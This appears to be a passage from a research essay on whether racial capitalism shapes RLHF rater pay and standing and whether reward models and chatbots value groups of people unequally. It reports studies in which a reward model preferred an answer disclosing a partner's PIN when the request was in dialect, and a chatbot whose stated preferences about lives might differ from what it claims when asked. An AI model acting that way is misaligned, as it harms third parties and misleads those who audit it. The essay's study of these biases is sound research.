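A company that pays a Kenyan $2 and an American $15 does not necessarily value the Kenyan less as a person, because wages can change without anyone's opinion of a group changing. The Washington Post, quoted in the newsletter The Tynan Files, reported that pay on some Remotasks projects in the Philippines fell from $10 a task to less than one cent. This happened around 2021, when the platform expanded into India and Venezuela. The most likely explanation is that Remotasks could now choose from many more people who needed work, not that its managers had suddenly come to value Filipinos less.

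But Melamed's theory does not depend on managers' opinions. Melamed would mainly ask why these people had to accept one cent and why a company could impose such a cut on them.

A dollar buys more in Nairobi than in New York, so comparing dollar wages exaggerates how much worse off a Kenyan rater is than an American one. Almost every job pays less in Kenya, and people don't usually treat a Kenyan nurse's low salary as evidence of what American hospitals think of Kenyans.

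Nurses, though, work for separate hospitals with separate budgets, whereas two raters may work for one platform, and the developer may put their comparisons into one dataset. Lower living costs help explain why Kenyan raters can accept a lower wage, but those costs don't make their comparisons less useful to the developer. They don't make the wage enough to live on, either. Most workers in WageIndicator's survey earned at least the local legal minimum but less than the Living Tariff, which is based on Kenyan prices.

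Differences in skill explain much of the pay gap between experts and generalists. A doctor who can spot a dangerous error in a medical answer has a scarce skill, and race isn't needed to explain a high fee for it. But skill doesn't explain well why pay for the same task differs between countries, especially since so many of the Kenyan workers have degrees. Language can be a real difference in skill, but it can also be a matter of prestige. Mushro writes that recordings of Spanish from Spain can earn more than three times as much as recordings of Latin American Spanish. A customer building a product for Madrid has a good reason to want Spanish from Spain, but a customer who wants it only because they think it is better Spanish is treating its speakers as superior.

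Many people earn more from this work than from other jobs they could get. In Venezuela, labelling platforms pay in hard currency and provide a higher and steadier income than local jobs, according to *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A Filipino video annotator quoted in Eco-Business' *AI boom is dream and nightmare for workers in Global South* said the tedious work was "still worth it" after their monthly income rose from 12,000 pesos to about 40,000.

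This objection is right that boycotting poor countries would leave these workers worse off, but it does not explain why their alternatives are so bad. The bargaining model of Kofi Bright and colleagues predicts that people will accept unequal terms when they have nothing better. South African miners also had reasons to take mining jobs. A job can improve someone's life and still have terms that depend on an unjust history.

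In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey of American raters, 80% of the workers who reported their race were white. A quarter of the sample was on public assistance, and 22% had been homeless because they could not afford housing. A Missouri man who rates Google search results said that low-paid people in the industry "are not even treated as humans". White Americans can evidently feel devalued by this work too, which suggests that ordinary class exploitation explains much of the low pay.

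Theorists of racial capitalism don't claim that white workers live well, and $15 an hour is still several times what many Kenyan workers get. The more serious problem is that the survey's wage section compares employees with contractors but not white workers with Black or Hispanic ones, so it can't show whether American raters face a racial pay gap.

*Nationality.* The projects that explain their pay rates set them by country. A white Kenyan and a Black Kenyan with the same experience would presumably get the same rate, and both would get less than a Black American. Low pay also extends to white Europeans. *CrossNews-UA* (2025), a dataset of news stories in Ukrainian and three other languages, set pay to match Ukraine's minimum wage of $1.12 an hour. That is less than the lowest figure TIME reported for Kenya, though the years and the work were different. The project had a limited grant,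 but it treated its workers considerately, paying something even for certain rejected tasks, and they rated it 4.98 out of 5.

Defenders of the theory can reply that "race" has never meant only skin colour, so Ukrainians, like the Irish under British rule, could in principle be a racialised group. But they need evidence of this other than Ukrainians' low wages, such as employers describing Ukrainians as naturally suited to tedious work.

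There is more independent evidence for countries that Europeans once colonised. Pidoux and colleagues note that outsourcing companies often choose locations for their historical ties as well as their low wages, as French companies do in Madagascar, a former French colony. Such choices connect today's pay to colonial history even if no manager sorts workers by race.

Another common reply, that the profits stay elsewhere, is about who benefits from low wages and cannot show that race is the reason for them. Meta invested $14 billion in Scale AI in 2025, while labellers on Scale's platforms in poorer countries earned cents per task. Scale's owners gained from the investment and the labellers did not, but American raters don't share in these gains either. Some of the income also stays in Africa, where six of the 17 companies that Pidoux and colleagues mapped have their headquarters.

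### How far the pay evidence supports the theory

The pay evidence only partly supports the weak version of the theory, that pay follows racial lines. Raters and similar workers in mostly non-white countries often earn less than those in the United States and Western Europe, but the case of Ukraine suggests that national wage levels may explain this pattern better than race does. Within countries, where nationality and living costs vary less, there is almost no evidence either way. A developer could fill much of this gap by publishing its raters' hourly earnings by race, country and task, with unpaid time counted in the hours.

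The evidence supports some parts of the middle version, which adds a mechanism, better than others. There is good evidence that people with few alternatives accept bad terms, and reasonable evidence that companies use location to decide who is offered those terms. Location is tied to race through colonial history, so it could play part of the role the theory gives to race. The wage figures don't show that anyone takes lower pay as a sign of lower ability.

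The closest evidence for that belief comes from outside AI. JustJobs Network's *Are Online Work Platforms Creating a Frictionless Global Labor Market?* (2016) analysed 44 months of hiring on a Spanish-language freelance website. Employers in Spain were 42% less likely to hire workers from less developed countries, even after accounting for the workers' recorded characteristics and asking prices. The researchers attribute this to a lack of information about foreign applicants, which may lead employers to use country as a rough guide to quality. Employers could be relying on a stereotype, or they might reasonably prefer someone in their own time zone who knows the Spanish market.

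That website handled ordinary freelance jobs between 2012 and 2015, and employers there chose individual workers. But a developer that buys comparisons through a contractor may never see a rater's name or country. If developers think less of lower-paid raters' judgement, the evidence should appear in how they check, discard and weight those raters' work.

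## Does cheap labour mean discounted judgement?

Applied to feedback pools, the theory of racial capitalism gives a short argument:

1. Developers recruit raters from labour markets that price people unequally.
2. Those prices partly follow racial lines.
3. Developers discount the judgements of people whose labour is cheap.
4. So the make-up of feedback pools reflects an unequal valuing of people.

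The pay evidence supports premise 1 well but premise 2 only in part, because nationality explains much of the gap. Neither premise is about what anyone thinks of a rater's judgement. A hospital may pay its porters far less than its surgeons and still act at once when a porter reports a fire. The argument needs premise 3 to get from unequal wages to people being valued unequally.

A developer could discount a judgement by giving it less influence on the reward model. It could also deny the judgement standing by not treating the rater's disagreement as a reason to reconsider. Both kinds of discount are relative to how the developer treats other raters' judgements. If it ignores every rater's objections, it may be treating them all badly, but it isn't discounting the judgements of low-paid raters in particular.

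### Cheap raters can have more influence

Suppose a developer spends $10,000 on raters who earn $2 an hour and another $10,000 on raters who earn $100 an hour. Everyone makes 20 comparisons an hour. The $2 raters supply 100,000 comparisons and the $100 raters supply 2,000. If every comparison counts equally, the lower wage gives the $2 raters 98% of the influence.

People from poorer countries can make up much of an important rater pool, as they did for OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* includes a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 of the roughly 40 raters answered. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The percentages fit 18 answers to the nationality question: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. The World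 Bank classes the home countries of 13 of these 18 as low- or middle-income. Even if everyone who didn't answer came from a rich country, those 13 would be about a third of the pool.

Ten of the 19 described themselves as Southeast Asian, six as white and two as Black, and people could choose more than one answer. The published list had no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshis probably chose "Southeast Asian".

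The raters ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The training formula averaged over the comparisons from each prompt, so a person's influence depended on how many prompts they ranked. If the work had been divided evenly, each rater would have had about 2.5% of the influence, and the 13 people from poorer countries would together have had about a third. OpenAI did not publish the actual division.

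The survey is weaker evidence about pay. It recorded raters' nationality but not where they lived or what they earned. Seventeen of the 19 respondents agreed that their pay was fair and nobody disagreed, although people who feel badly treated may not fill in a client's questionnaire. InstructGPT shows that raters from low-wage countries can have a lot of influence, but not that these raters were cheap to hire.

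### Did "delve" come from African raters?

In 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote online that he lost interest in a business pitch when he noticed the word "delve", which he took as a sign of ChatGPT. Many of those who objected were Nigerians, for whom the word is ordinary. In *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, the programmer Willison (2024) summarised the journalist Alex Hern's proposed explanation for ChatGPT's use of the word. Companies such as OpenAI often send annotation work to countries like Nigeria, where people speak excellent English and wages are low. If raters there preferred answers in their own formal English, RLHF would teach chatbots to write that way.

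If Hern's theory is right, it would be a counterexample to premise 3. Articles on the medical research site PubMed were using "delve" 10 to 100 times more than a few years earlier, and the theory would mean that some of the industry's worst-paid workers had changed how scientists all over the world write.

There is fairly good evidence that something in post-training causes chatbots' odd vocabulary. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base version of Meta's Llama model and a post-trained version continue nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts. The base model used "underscore" as a verb about four times per million words, and the post-trained model about 125 times. Of 32 words that other researchers had called typical of AI, 28 became more common after post-training. Post-training included both DPO and instruction fine-tuning, so this comparison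 alone can't show whether the raters caused the change.

Juzek and Ward therefore ran an experiment with 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. Each person saw pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one of which had many more of the words that Llama had picked up in post-training. The researchers excluded almost half of the participants for failing attention checks, reading too fast or not finishing. The rest chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Even a preference that small could matter, because it corresponds to a lead of about 0.1 on the reward model's scale. If training magnified that lead tenfold, as in the earlier worked example, a model that started out equally likely to give either version would give the preferred one 72% of the time.

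The result is less certain than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but tested whether its average was above zero instead of above 50%. Their reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only one and a half standard errors above 50%, a gap that chance could produce fairly often.

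We also can't draw conclusions about "delve" or about Africa from the experiment. The researchers removed every abstract containing the best-known AI words, including "delve", because participants might recognise them. They recruited nobody from richer countries, so we can't know whether Americans would have chosen differently.

Juzek and Ward's earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), looked for the dialect directly by searching the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many countries, for 21 words that ChatGPT overuses. They found no sign that the words were especially common in any national variety. But the search could easily have missed a real difference, because the corpus has only about a million words for most countries, and a rare word might appear only a handful of times in that much text.

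In the same study, 201 people in India compared abstracts with and without the overused words. When the first sentence contained a form of "delve", they chose the version without the words about 58% of the time. This seems to contradict the idea that raters in poorer countries like "delve", but by 2024 many participants may have learned to associate it with AI. People who rated answers before ChatGPT came out could not have made that association.

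OpenAI's disclosures about its raters don't support Hern's theory either. None of the 18 InstructGPT raters who gave a nationality was Nigerian or Kenyan, and only one was from Africa. There is also no evidence that the Kenyans at Sama supplied any preference comparisons. Hern's theory depends on there having been many African raters. They may have been among those who didn't answer, or in the later pools for ChatGPT, but no public record shows this.

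An article quoted by ayjay (2025), in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?*, suggests that chatbots picked up Nigerian usage from the internet text they learned from, rather than from raters. But Llama's base model also learned from internet text, and it used these words much less than the model did after post-training. Juzek and Ward also found the words far less common in Wikipedia, news and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing.

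It is also unclear whether a preference for "delve" would be especially Nigerian in origin. A Nigerian writer in Flaming Hydra's *Delving Into Reader's Digest* guesses that Nigerians took the word from *Reader's Digest*, an American magazine. Chatbots also favour similar words in languages that Nigerian raters are unlikely to have judged. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning something like "emphasise" in 24 of the 34 languages in which it was compared with human writers. This evidence against Hern is weaker than it looks, though. If most of the raters' comparisons were in English, as at least 96% of InstructGPT's data was, a model could learn to favour formal words in English and then do the same in other languages.

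Raters influence a model only by choosing among the answers it gives them, so a rater who prefers "colour" can't vote for it if both answers have "color". Schools in Nigeria and Kenya teach British spelling, but *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) treats American English as the usual default of chatbots. It looks for the cause in six collections of pretraining text and 21 post-training datasets.

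Juzek and Ward suggest that raters' working conditions may matter more than their dialect. A rater hurrying through unfamiliar text may take "intricate" or "underscore" as a sign of quality, because spotting a word is quicker than checking an argument. Badly paid raters anywhere might then favour the same words, and this preference would reflect time pressure rather than African taste. The explanation fits what researchers know about raters' preference for style over content, but nobody has tested it by giving some raters more time than others.

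Raters probably helped to cause the overuse, but the link to African raters is unproven. Even if Hern is right, no developer asked Nigerians how a chatbot should write. They would have influenced it by accident, from what Juzek and Ward call "positions of economic precarity rather than positions of power".

Readers who now distrust this vocabulary may be doing more to devalue African writers than the developers are. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the writer Olang responds to the charge that he sounds like a machine by arguing that ChatGPT writes like him and millions of others who had the same kind of schooling. He loses readers who reject his work on these grounds, even though they may have no view about Kenyans at all.

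### Experts, and judges that cost almost nothing

Developers pay credentialed experts more and take their judgement more seriously, which seems to fit premise 3. In *The write stuff* (George, 2024), a journalist describes writing training material for an AI alongside novelists and academics, for better pay than they were used to. But an expert's pay and standing can both come from scarce knowledge, without either causing the other. A developer consults a cardiologist about a drug dose because the cardiologist knows about drug doses, and would have the same reason to consult one who worked for nothing.

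To separate the effect of pay from the effect of knowledge, we would have to compare people who know the same things but earn different amounts, such as cardiologists in Nairobi and Boston. If a developer overruled the Nairobi cardiologists more often on the same medical questions, though both groups were equally accurate, that would be good evidence for premise 3. A general comparison of doctors with crowdworkers can't provide that evidence, because the two groups differ in both knowledge and pay.

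Experts' influence is also hard to summarise in one number. In the budget example above, the $100 raters have 2% of the overall influence. But if they are doctors, and only doctors judge the medical prompts, they have all the human influence on how the chatbot talks about illness. An average can therefore hide a division of labour in which low-paid people judge tone and well-paid people judge facts.

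AI feedback is a more direct problem for premise 3. According to Coyne, it is much cheaper than human feedback, and early studies found that it works about as well or better. Developers have responded by using more of it, so the cheapest source of judgements has gained influence because it is cheap, the opposite of what the premise predicts.

An AI judge gains no standing from judging. If it applies a principle in a way the developer dislikes, the developer can reword the principle or change the model. Although the model has no wage or race, its use affects the people it could replace. In the bargaining model discussed earlier, whoever loses less when a deal fails is more likely to get the better terms, and a developer with a usable AI judge loses very little when a rater walks away.

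### How being replaceable could cost raters their say

Premise 3 is false as a general claim about influence, because low-paid workers can have a lot of influence. It is more promising as a claim about standing, because low-paid workers are usually easy to replace, and developers give replaceable workers tighter instructions, remove them more readily and listen to them less.

Low-paid raters' judgements could be discounted without any prejudice. Suppose a researcher who costs $100 an hour spends ten minutes discussing a disputed comparison with a rater. That time costs about $17, which would buy more than eight hours of work from a rater on $2 an hour but less than seven minutes from an expert on $150. A manager who cares only about cost will talk to the expert but replace the $2 rater. If wages follow racial lines, so will decisions about whose objections to hear, even if the manager has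 no opinion about anyone's worth. Melamed's theory predicts this kind of result.

OpenAI's tests illustrate how replaceable raters can be. The researchers divided the InstructGPT raters into five groups, trained a reward model on four and used it to predict the fifth group's choices. It predicted 69.6% of them correctly, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices it had learned from. OpenAI could therefore have dropped any one group and lost little accuracy. The groups were not based on nationality, and an average over all prompts would hide a small number on which, say, Bangladeshis and Americans strongly disagreed. But a company that looked only at the average would have little reason to worry about losing any particular rater.

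Two projects from 2022 fit the prediction that developers give less standing to raters from poorer countries. Anthropic let its American crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely for themselves, while OpenAI had the mostly Asian and American raters for InstructGPT follow detailed instructions. OpenAI's earlier paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), doesn't fit. Of the 21 raters who answered a survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and white Americans were the most likely to be in the pool. The researchers still set out to produce summaries that were good "according to our judgments", so Coyne puts this project in the same class as InstructGPT. Its raters had no more standing than InstructGPT's, although a larger share of them were American. In these three cases, the company and its aims predict raters' standing better than nationality does, but three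 cases are far too few to settle the question.

The InstructGPT raters also seem to have had people to talk to. The researchers answered their questions and changed confusing instructions, and raters thanked them in the survey for communicating well. This was a small team on a research project, where conversation was easy. Raters could ask what the standard was, but nothing suggests that they could change it by disagreeing.

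The most direct claim of stricter removal comes from the African technology site Techsoma, which writes that African workers who train AI face "pay disparities, abrupt terminations, and access restrictions" that Western workers don't. The comparison is too sweeping about dismissals, since GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 Americans in 2025. Restrictions on whole countries are better evidence of unequal treatment, but they have little to do with anyone's judgement. A platform that blocks Nigerian accounts because it fears fraud excludes people before it has seen any of their comparisons.

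Such exclusion takes away workers' influence as well as their standing, which restores some support for premise 3. In 2022, Anthropic turned down cheap crowdworkers from abroad because its researchers doubted the quality of their work, though they had not tested this systematically.

Removal records could settle much of this. A platform would need to list each rater's country, pay, accuracy on hidden test questions, and the date and reason for any removal. Raters could add their race if they wished. If, among people who scored between 70% and 75%, the platform had removed 30% of the Kenyans and 10% of the Americans, that would be strong evidence of a stricter rule for Kenyans. Comparing Kenyans on different wages would show whether pay mattered within one country, and comparing Black and white Americans on the same wage would show whether race mattered.

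Removal records don't show whose arguments a developer accepts, but an experiment could help. Staff could read the same written objection to a company rule, attributed at random to a rater in Nairobi or Toronto who earned $3 or $30 an hour. If staff accepted it less often from the $3 rater in both cities, low pay itself would be lowering raters' standing. If they accepted it less often from Nairobi at both wages, the cause would be the country. Varying the rater's name within one city could test for race. The experiment would cost little, and a developer could run it on its own managers in an afternoon. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, or removal records detailed enough for the comparison.

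### Writers who apply racial capitalism to AI

A few writers have applied the concept of racial capitalism directly to machine learning. They write mainly about wages, surveillance and policing, and none examines preference comparisons.

Hampton (2021) makes the most sweeping claim in *Techno Racial Capitalism*, a one-page definition, writing that "ghost workers", many of them racialised and some of them prisoners, earn "slave wages" for making sense of data. This asserts premises 1 and 2, but Hampton gives no pay figures and doesn't compare racial groups. Hampton's further claim that billions of racialised people "have no say" resembles premise 3, but it is about people whose livelihoods increasingly depend on machine learning. Most of them have never rated anything, so the claim could be true even if raters do have a say.

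Earl (2021), in *Towards an Abolitionist AI*, starts from the strong version of the theory, Gilmore's view that capitalism requires inequality and racism entrenches it. Because Earl assumes the connection between race and capitalism, the paper can't be evidence for it. The paper is about the role of historically Black colleges in American computing and mentions annotators once, in a list of practices that could help. Earl calls for employers to recognise and reward annotators and others whose value "is extracted and erased". Earl also asks for marginalised people to share control of how technology develops, which would give them standing as well as better pay.

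*Exploiting the Margin* (Colón Vargas, 2024) does more to defend premise 1. It draws on journalism to describe data labellers who earned as little as $1.77 a task and moderators in Kenya who worked under constant surveillance. For premise 2, it relies on the general history of racial capitalism and the claim that these workers come disproportionately from vulnerable groups. Its longest example is a $328 million settlement over money that Uber and Lyft had wrongly taken from drivers in New York. This is a good example of companies underpaying gig workers, but the paper doesn't break the drivers down by race, and they weren't training chatbots.

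Colón Vargas comes closest to premise 3 when writing that undervalued minority workers sustain systems "they cannot equally access or shape". Access and shaping need to be considered separately. A Bangladeshi who ranked hundreds of prompts for InstructGPT did more to shape it than nearly all of its American users, but lacked the power to decide what counted as a good answer. The paper appeared two years after InstructGPT and could have made this distinction, yet it treats low pay, bias and exclusion as parts of a single pattern.

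*The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (2021) makes the best-developed case, though it discusses colonialism rather than racial capitalism. In support of premise 1, it reports that workers at Samasource (later renamed Sama) earned about $8 a day, while the company made $19 million in 2019. For premise 2, it describes how European colonisers justified paying colonised people less by calling them "uncivilized" and suited to gruelling physical work, and mostly kept them out of banking, insurance and trade. In this history, low pay did go with a low opinion of people's abilities, as the argument requires. The paper suggests that data labelling continues this history, but it doesn't show that today's platforms or their clients hold similar beliefs.

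Its argument about power is more useful for premise 3. On Mechanical Turk, the client can offer as little as one cent for a task, understate how long it will take, and reject the finished work. The platform also keeps workers anonymous, so it is hard for them to build a relationship with a client who might come to trust their judgement. Adding more people from poor countries to such a system would give them work but no power. The paper cites a warning about "participation-washing", in which a project gains moral credit just because people took part.

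Mechanical Turk's rules let clients reject work, and those rules apply to Americans too, including the mostly white crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 pool. The power to reject work is good evidence that workers have little say in this labour market. It would be evidence about race only if someone showed that clients use it more harshly against some groups than others.

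## Do trained models value groups of people unequally?

A reward model can affect people who have never rated anything, because it scores text about them and text in their languages and dialects. If capitalism ranks groups of people by worth, as Melamed argues, some of that ranking could end up in these scores. Researchers have found several kinds of unequal scoring but have much less evidence of its cause.

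### Low scores for the names of groups

In the "greatest thing ever" test by Christian and colleagues, each of the ten reward models scored every item in its vocabulary, including word fragments and bits of computer code. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 had about 128,000 items, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 had about 256,000. One Llama-based model ranked "homosexuals" second to last, between "jihadists" and a piece of code. A Gemma-based model from the same developer ranked "blacks" among its 22 lowest items, tied with "pathologist".

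To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a public website where visitors see two things that have Wikipedia entries and choose the one they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices among some 7,500 items. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking and had the reward models score the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" The website's users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, in the top 3%, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average, in the bottom eighth.

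The researchers suspect that reward models learn from the abusive text in harmlessness training to give these names low scores. Hate-speech detectors have made a similar mistake, flagging harmless sentences that contain "Muslim" or "mosque". The low score for "pathologist" fits this explanation, since raters presumably have nothing against pathologists but the word often appears near death and injury. "Human sexual activity" also ranked much lower among the models (5,913th) than among the website's users (45th).

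Another result suggests that the models give these words low scores whatever the question, rather than rating the groups as bad. The researchers searched one model for the lowest-scoring answers of two or three vocabulary items. "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest thing" question and a "worst thing" question. If the model had rated Jews as bad, the word should have scored high on the second question.

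Avoidance can still do harm, because a chatbot that learned from such scores might leave out mentions of Black or gay people when they are relevant to an answer. Melamed's theory does not require anyone to intend this, so the harmlessness explanation could fit it. But that explanation does not involve wages or profits. A charity with well-paid raters would probably get the same result if it trained on the same abusive text.

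The test also has limits as a measure of value. "Black people" is a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, because naming any race sounds like a claim of racial superiority. A reward model that scored "White people" just as low would not be ranking one race above the other. The website's users were volunteers who saw pictures as well as words, and they had compared some items as few as six times. The models' rankings also matched the users' rankings less closely for the lowest-ranked items than for the highest, so an exact position near the bottom means little. The test is also unlike normal use, since chatbots seldom answer in one word.

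A better test would use a full answer and change only a marker of identity. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that adds "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of an otherwise identical answer. If the score changes, the model is responding to the identity rather than the answer's quality.

### Stereotypes and opinions

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) cites that work as evidence of bias and tests seven open reward models for stereotypes. In one test item, a Christian and a Muslim flee after a bomb explodes, and the question is who planted it. Without more information, the right answer is "unknown". One model never gave "unknown" the highest score, while another tended to score it highest even when the text contained the answer. In a second test, two of the seven models tended to score stereotyped sentences about racial groups above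 sentences that contradicted the stereotype. The other five showed no consistent pattern.

Elle also asked whose opinions reward models score highly, using 493 questions from American opinion surveys. The method converts a model's scores for the possible answers into the opinions of a hypothetical population. If a model scores "agree" 0.4 points above "disagree", the Bradley–Terry formula gives a population in which 60% agree. If 70% of a real group agrees, the two differ by 10 percentage points and the alignment score for that question is 0.9. If 90% of another group agrees, the score is 0.7.

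Averaged over all the questions, the seven models came closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. They were also relatively close to the opinions of people earning under $30,000 a year. We would expect the opposite if reward models favoured the opinions of the people who benefit most from the economy.

The models ranked racial and ethnic groups differently, with no clear racial order shared by most of them. Elle measured how similar the seven rankings were, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Similarity was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for supporters of different parties, and only 0.3 for ethnic groups.

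The result for income may partly come from the method. If a model gives every answer nearly the same score, the formula treats this as a population split almost evenly between the answers. The model will then look most like the group whose members disagree most with each other, even if it has learned nothing about that group's views. Elle also collected most of the data in 2024, from models that are now old. Agreement with a group's survey answers is also a poor measure of how much a model values that group, because a model could match those answers and still give the group's name a low score.

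### African American English

In the United States, dialect is more closely tied to race than survey opinions are. Many Black Americans speak African American English, which has its own grammar and pronunciation. Others have often treated it as bad English, and some researchers call it African American Language to avoid that implication.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Software then translated the prompts and answers into African American English, a change that should not affect which answer is better. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 in the worst cases, though for five of the models the drop could have been due to chance.

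Some of the errors affected safety. When a prompt asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model gave a refusal the higher score. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

The researchers then kept the prompt in African American English and compared scores for the same answer in that dialect and in mainstream English. Every model scored the mainstream version higher. Training on these scores would teach a chatbot to reply in mainstream English even to people who write in African American English. Some of them may prefer that, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than a mainstream one. But the reward models probably did not learn this preference from such speakers, because the researchers found very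 little African American English in the comparisons that developers train on.

The translation software is the main weakness of the study. Speakers of the dialect rated the output of one part of it only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have marked down awkward writing rather than the dialect. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, many of them tweets. Nine of the models scored African American English higher, six scored mainstream English higher and two showed no clear difference. This test also has a weakness, because the texts were not answers to any prompt. The evidence that reward models make more mistakes in the dialect is therefore stronger than the evidence that they generally score it lower.

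*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) also found no consistent preference. Elle gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in mainstream English and African American English, with the same correct answer to both versions of each problem. On average, scores were higher for mainstream English on algorithm problems and higher for African American English on logic and planning problems. The differences were small and may have little effect on a chatbot. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so training does not determine how scores for answers to different prompts should compare.

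### Values that come from the base model

*The Dialect Tax* also examines base models, which raters have not yet influenced. All nine were worse at predicting African American English than mainstream English with the same meaning, giving each successive piece of text a probability about 43% lower on average. When Elle put reasoning problems into African American English, the accuracy of finished chatbots also fell, by about 3 percentage points. Garbling some of the letters or translating the problems into another language lowered accuracy by about 1 point at most.

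Part of the disadvantage therefore exists before any rater makes a comparison. Elle trained no models, so the study cannot show how much the later stages add.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical comparisons and settings, so any difference between the two had to come from the base model. The Llama-based models ranked words about personal achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "family", lower. The same difference was present in Llama and Gemma before any reward training.

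Training on raters' comparisons reduced this gap but did not quickly remove it. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. The Llama and Gemma models came close together after roughly 100,000 comparisons, but reward models built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both at that point. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have preserved more of each base model's leanings than full training would.

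The same raters' judgements can thus produce reward models with different values. One developer trained both the model with "blacks" near the bottom of its list and the model with "homosexuals" near the bottom on the same comparisons. The raters therefore cannot explain why the two lists differ, although they could still be one reason that both lists contain minority groups.

This weakens any argument that attributes a reward model's values directly to the people in its feedback pool. A defender of the theory could reply that pretraining text is also unequal, because some groups have had more chance to publish and others have had more abuse written about them. That is plausible, but it is an argument about who wrote the pretraining text and doesn't involve the pay or treatment of raters.

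### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known evidence that a chatbot values groups unequally comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They repeatedly showed chatbots two hypothetical outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They also swapped the order of the options, in case a chatbot tended to pick whichever came first. They used these choices to calculate a utility for each outcome, a number for how strongly the chatbot favoured it. A reward model's scores come from raters' choices in much the same way.

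Some of the outcomes were different numbers of lives in different countries. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted to the chatbot's choices for that country. The exchange rate between two countries comes from the numbers of lives in each that have equal utility.

Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, while b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, and about ten American lives have the same utility. Mazeika and colleagues report roughly this ten-to-one rate for GPT-4o, a chatbot that OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4o also placed lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. The researchers note that it might deny any such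 preference if asked directly.

A rate of ten to one is less exact than it sounds. In the example, halving the difference in b from 2.3 to 1.15 would cut the rate from ten to about three. Small changes in how often a chatbot picks "A" can therefore cause large changes in the number of lives.

GPT-4o's choices ranked Pakistani lives above American ones. This conflicts with a simple version of the theory, in which chatbots absorb the labour market's ranking of people, because American raters earn far more than Pakistani ones. GPT-4o might have learned to favour people in poorer countries, but that would not explain why Japan ranked above the United States. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data makes large models' values similar to one another, but they did not test where this ranking came from.

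Defenders of the theory can fairly say that it concerns how people and institutions treat each other, and that a chatbot's hypothetical choices do not raise anyone's wages in Pakistan. But then they cannot count a chatbot that ranks Pakistani lives low as evidence for the theory, and they would need to treat the low scores for "Black people" with the same caution.

Other questions can produce a different order. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier audit in which Kerche and colleagues put 20 million questions about places to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. Some were matters of taste, such as which country has more beautiful people. GPT-4o-mini tended to favour rich Western places, and GPT-4o's answers differed from it in less than 3% of cases. GPT-4o thus seems to have favoured richer countries in questions about places while ranking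 Pakistani lives above American ones, so neither result alone shows how it "values" a nationality.

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether such preferences also depend on the chatbot's task. They gave five models a series of choices, both as plain questions and as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. Each model could reason briefly before choosing. GPT-4o was not among the five, so the study does not directly test the ten-to-one figure.

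The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed across contexts. For example, saving a life ranked above receiving money whatever the model was writing. Rankings within a category were less stable, and preventing deaths in different regions of the world was one of the least stable categories. In the worst case, one model's rankings of human-life outcomes in two contexts had a correlation of only 0.42. About 61% of all outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

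For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When the researchers compared human lives with money, the highest was 1.89 times the lowest. These rates are ratios of utilities, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated numbers of lives, so we can't use the 2.47 to adjust the ten-to-one result. But the variation shows that a model's exchange rates depend on how the question is asked.

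When the five models compared countries, even the plain question shifted every model's ranking towards richer countries, while the video script shifted it towards poorer ones. On matters of taste, the models from Mistral, Alibaba and Anthropic favoured poorer countries overall. A researcher looking for evidence for or against a global racial ranking could probably find it by choosing the right context.

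### Safety training in other languages

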